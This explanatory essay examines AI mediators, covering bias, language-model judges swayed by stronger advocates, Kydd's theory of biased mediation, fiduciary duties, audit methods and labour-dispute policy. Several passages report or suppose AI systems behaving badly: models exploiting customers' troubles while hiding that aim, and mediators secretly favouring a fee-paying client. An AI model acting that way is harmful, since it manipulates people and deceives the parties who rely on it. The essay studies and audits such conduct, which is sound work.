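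Language models may also be less swayed than people by some irrelevant details. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model was more formalistic than the judges and behaved more like law students. This formalism reduces favouritism towards a sympathetic party, but it may suit a judge better than a mediator, who has to consider what the parties want as well as what the law says.

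### How well each side argues

The side that argues better may still sway a neutral mediator. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the original judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and 20 other model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, decided the cases. The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits had mattered.

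Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. Some advocates might have thought of better legal points, so Suttle and Lillis also gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. This narrowed the gap for 14 of the 20 judges, but never significantly, which suggests that much of the advantage came from presentation. Reversing the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with a small OpenAI model set to reason as little as possible.

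These cases were unusually close, and a mediator, unlike a judge, can propose a compromise instead of choosing a winner. The results still suggest that a party who can afford a better AI advocate would get better proposals from the mediator. If both sides had the same AI advocate, it could instead narrow the gap between a large company and a customer without a lawyer.

Private meetings may be riskier than joint ones. Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide each case without hearing any arguments, then gave them an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw the argument together with the facts, as if for the first time, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own decision. GPT-5.1 did not show this weakness. A mediator that meets each side alone could drift towards whichever side it spoke to last, though this may depend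 heavily on the model.

### When a known bias helps

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that some mediators are effective because everyone knows which side they favour. He considers a mediator who has its own information about how far one side will go and tries to persuade the other side to give way.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer has a limit of either $60 or $100, with equal probability, and the seller, whose limit is $40, can name one price. Asking for $60 always brings a sale and a gain of $20. Asking for $100 brings a gain of $60 half the time, or $30 on average, so the seller asks for $100 and half the negotiations fail. Now suppose a mediator can use data on past sales to identify the buyer's limit with 80% accuracy. A seller who trusts the mediator should ask for whichever limit it reports.

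A neutral mediator who only wants a deal would always report $60, because every buyer accepts that price. The seller knows this, ignores the report and asks for $100, and the mediator is useless. A mediator who also cares about the seller's gain has a reason to be honest. Let *β* be how much the mediator values each dollar the seller gains, and *M* what it loses if the talks fail. When the mediator believes the limit is $100, an honest report brings it 48*β* − 0.2*M* and a false one brings it 20*β*, so it is honest if

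*β* > *M*/140.

If failing to reach a deal costs the mediator $10, it has to value a dollar to the seller at just over 7 cents or more. When it believes the limit is $60, an honest report is better for the seller and makes a deal more likely, so it has no reason to lie.

| | Mediator the seller ignores | Mediator the seller believes |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that fail | 50% | 10% |
| Seller's average gain | $30 | $34 |
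| Buyer's average gain | $0 | $4 |

In this example, even the buyer gains on average from a mediator who favours the seller. But in Kydd's own model, a mediator can be too biased. It may want a high price so much that it urges the seller to hold out when the seller would rather give way if it knew the same facts.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had a reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russia warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was close to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd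 acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion was unimportant. He also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally, as his argument predicts. But governments choose which crises to mediate, so such comparisons are weak evidence.

The argument holds only if the mediator has information that did not come from the parties, since a buyer who wants a low price would tell the mediator, like anyone else, that $60 is the limit. The party receiving the advice must also know about the bias, because a hidden bias adds no credibility. And the argument covers only advice to give way. When the task is to build trust between two sides, however, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective,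 and so is one who cares only about cooperation, while one with moderate views of its own can succeed.

Mediators can also be credible for other reasons. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because a free press is more likely to expose them. Kydd objects that the mediators in economists' models are automata with no preferences, which no government's envoy could be. A simple program with a published rule can be such an automaton, and if the seller can verify that it always reports what its data show, the seller can believe it even if it has no bias. A language model is harder to verify, and if its deployer earns a fee per settlement, *M* is large. At *M* = $50, the mediator would have to value the seller's dollar at 36 cents for the seller to believe it.

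### Can a mediator be loyal to both sides?

One legal response to bias would be to treat the mediator's operator as a fiduciary, someone who owes another person a legal duty of loyalty, as a trustee or lawyer does. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding personal data should have such duties. Yang and Nyarko, who call their own mediator an "information fiduciary", summarise the dispute that followed. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that the label may do little except delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely covers people with duties to several parties, and that Khan and Pozen had confused a company's duties with those of its managers.

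Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for their mediator, which serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. That was true in their experiment, but a company offering the same service would need income. If that income came from marketplace sellers, Khan and Pozen's objection would fully apply.

Tuch's reply also doesn't settle what price a mediator should propose, because every dollar it gains for the seller comes from the buyer. A duty of loyalty can forbid the mediator from proposing $95 to favor a regular client, but it can't determine whether $45 or $95 is the right proposal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which discusses AI developers' duties to their users, argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it does no harm. It adds that correcting a system's outputs leaves the conflict in place, because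 the developer makes its next decision under the same incentives. On this view, a per-settlement fee or a rebate for large clients would itself be a breach, even without proof that the prices were unfair. This is probably the most useful thing the fiduciary label could add, since unfair prices are so hard to prove.

### How to test a mediator for bias

The easiest test for bias is to run the same dispute twice with the parties' identities swapped. An auditor could describe the bicycle's seller as the marketplace's regular client in one version and the buyer as the client in the other. If the mediator proposes $95 and then $45, switching the client has moved the price by $50. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) uses the same method for court work, pairing real decisions with copies that differ only in details such as a person's gender or nationality. Because a model's answers vary at random, the auditor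 should run each version many times.

An AI mediator can also run this test in live cases. A human mediator can't hear a dispute again without remembering the first hearing, but a model can read the two sides' statements in both orders and produce a proposal from each. If the proposals differ, the parties could see both.

Swapping identities won't expose a mediator that favours all sellers, because it would propose $85 in both versions. To find that bias, an auditor needs invented cases where each party's limit is known, so the auditor can calculate that $85 gives the seller 75% of the surplus. If a fair mediator's proposals vary around an even split with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an average bias of 5 points takes about 126 cases (7.85 × 0.2²/0.05²). An auditor could run that many in an afternoon, but they would show only how the mediator behaves in the test,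 and a deployer could change its instructions the next day.

Auditors could examine real conversations instead. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's troubles, and the programs were right 83% of the time. It was much harder to tell whether the deployer had ordered the exploitation or the model had done it unprompted. When the instructions told the model to hide its aim, the programs' scores on this question fell to between 53% and 61%, where 50% is guesswork. Two people who judged 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the programs on examples of hidden aims raised their score to 84% on models they had not seen. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require companies to register their commercial goals, so that nobody has to guess them.

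Publishing a mediator's instructions would have the same advantage, and the parties could read them before they began. The instructions would not reveal prejudices learned in training or a tendency to favour the better advocate. Deployers' own statistics are unlikely to reveal these biases either. *TourMart* (2026), which offers a way to audit AI travel agents for bias towards hotels and flights that pay a higher commission, notes that platforms measure whether travellers book. Booking figures don't show whether the agent found a better match or a more profitable one, and no platform publishes a measure that does. Similarly, a high settlement rate doesn't show whether a mediator favoured one side.

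Letting the parties choose the mediator together removes the obvious conflict of interest, but it works best when both are equally experienced. An insurer with thousands of claims will learn which mediators produce low settlements, while a claimant with one claim won't. If the insurer then agrees only to those mediators, every mediator has a reason to please insurers. Choosing at random from a list both sides accept would weaken that incentive.

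The right to refuse becomes much stronger if refusal leads to a second mediator. Suppose either side could reject the proposal and get another from a mediator that always proposed an even split. Refusing would then be worth $30 to each, and $70 would be the only price both would accept. But the second mediator would have to be independent, and two services that run on the same language model may share its biases.

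### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act lists some AI in dispute resolution as high-risk. The list, in Annex III, covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble refers to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A tool that estimates each side's chances at trial and suggests a settlement probably fits this description. A mediator that only proposes trades between shift schedules and pensions is a less clear case, because it never applies the law.

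These rules don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, suppliers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make identity-swap tests on real cases easier.

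Professional rules for human mediators are stricter about money. Under the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, mediators must decline a case if they can't be impartial and should not charge fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement. An AI service that charged per settlement would go against that advice, but the standards are voluntary unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they were written for people.

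Arbitration bodies have moved faster than regulators. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs the award. Bias would do more harm in arbitration than in mediation because the parties can't refuse the result. Suttle and Lillis's findings on skilled advocates and the order of arguments also apply more directly to arbitration.

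### Who would deploy a mediator in a strike?

An employer has the money and data to run an AI mediator during a strike, but the union would have good reason to distrust it. The employer would have the same reason to distrust one run by the union. The two could choose a mediator together in their contract, but because they negotiate only once every few years, they would see too few of its proposals to judge whether it was fair. The remaining option is a public agency, and in the United States the obvious candidate has been through a crisis.

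The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service has a budget of about $55 million a year and provides free or low-cost mediators for labour disputes. *Status of FMCS as of 12/11/2025* (2025), from New Mexico's public-sector labour board (PELRB), quotes a National Academy of Arbitrators estimate that the service is worth more than $500 million a year. The Academy has an interest in the service's survival, because the service also refers arbitrators to employers and unions.

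In March 2025 President Trump ordered cuts to the service, which laid off 93% of its staff, according to Brill's *Judge Reverses Trump Admin's Cuts To Mediation Agency* (2026). Proskauer's *SDNY Judge Says No to FMCS Mediation Cuts* (2026) reports that this left six mediators, who would handle only disputes involving at least 250 workers in health care or 1,000 in most other industries. Some states began looking for substitutes and were still looking after a federal judge ordered the government to rehire the staff, according to *States Take on Mediation Burdens After Trump Cuts Labor Agency*.

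Courts have since formally reversed the cuts. A federal court in Rhode Island struck down the president's order in November 2025, and a judge in New York cancelled the service's new policy on 30 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Vacates Trump Policy Curbing Labor Mediation Services* (2025). But in February 2026, *Questions Remain About FMCS Role After Trump Staff Cuts* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as pared down and its role as uncertain. A Senate committee voted in 2025 to keep the agency's funding at over $53 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Approves Budget to Keep Federal Mediation Service Afloat* (2025).

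Most of the disputes that lost their mediators in 2025 were small. An agency could cheaply run an AI mediator in hundreds of them a year, which would provide enough cases to audit it for bias.

But a public agency isn't neutral when the government is the employer, as it was for most workers in the large American stoppages of 2025. In California's strike of October 2026, a state-run mediator would have worked for one of the parties. Federal workers already accuse the mediation service of taking sides. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Sue FMCS for Memo Limiting Workers’ Arbitration Access* (2026) reports that their unions sued the service in May 2026 over a memo that limits some federal workers' access to arbitration.

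Many strikes happen because the union doesn't believe the firm's claim that it can't pay more. By Kydd's argument, the union would be more likely to believe this from an AI system that it had chosen and instructed itself, and that had read the firm's order book. The firm would have to show its most sensitive figures to a system working for the union, so it would probably agree only if the system ran in a sealed environment and could report nothing but a recommended wage.
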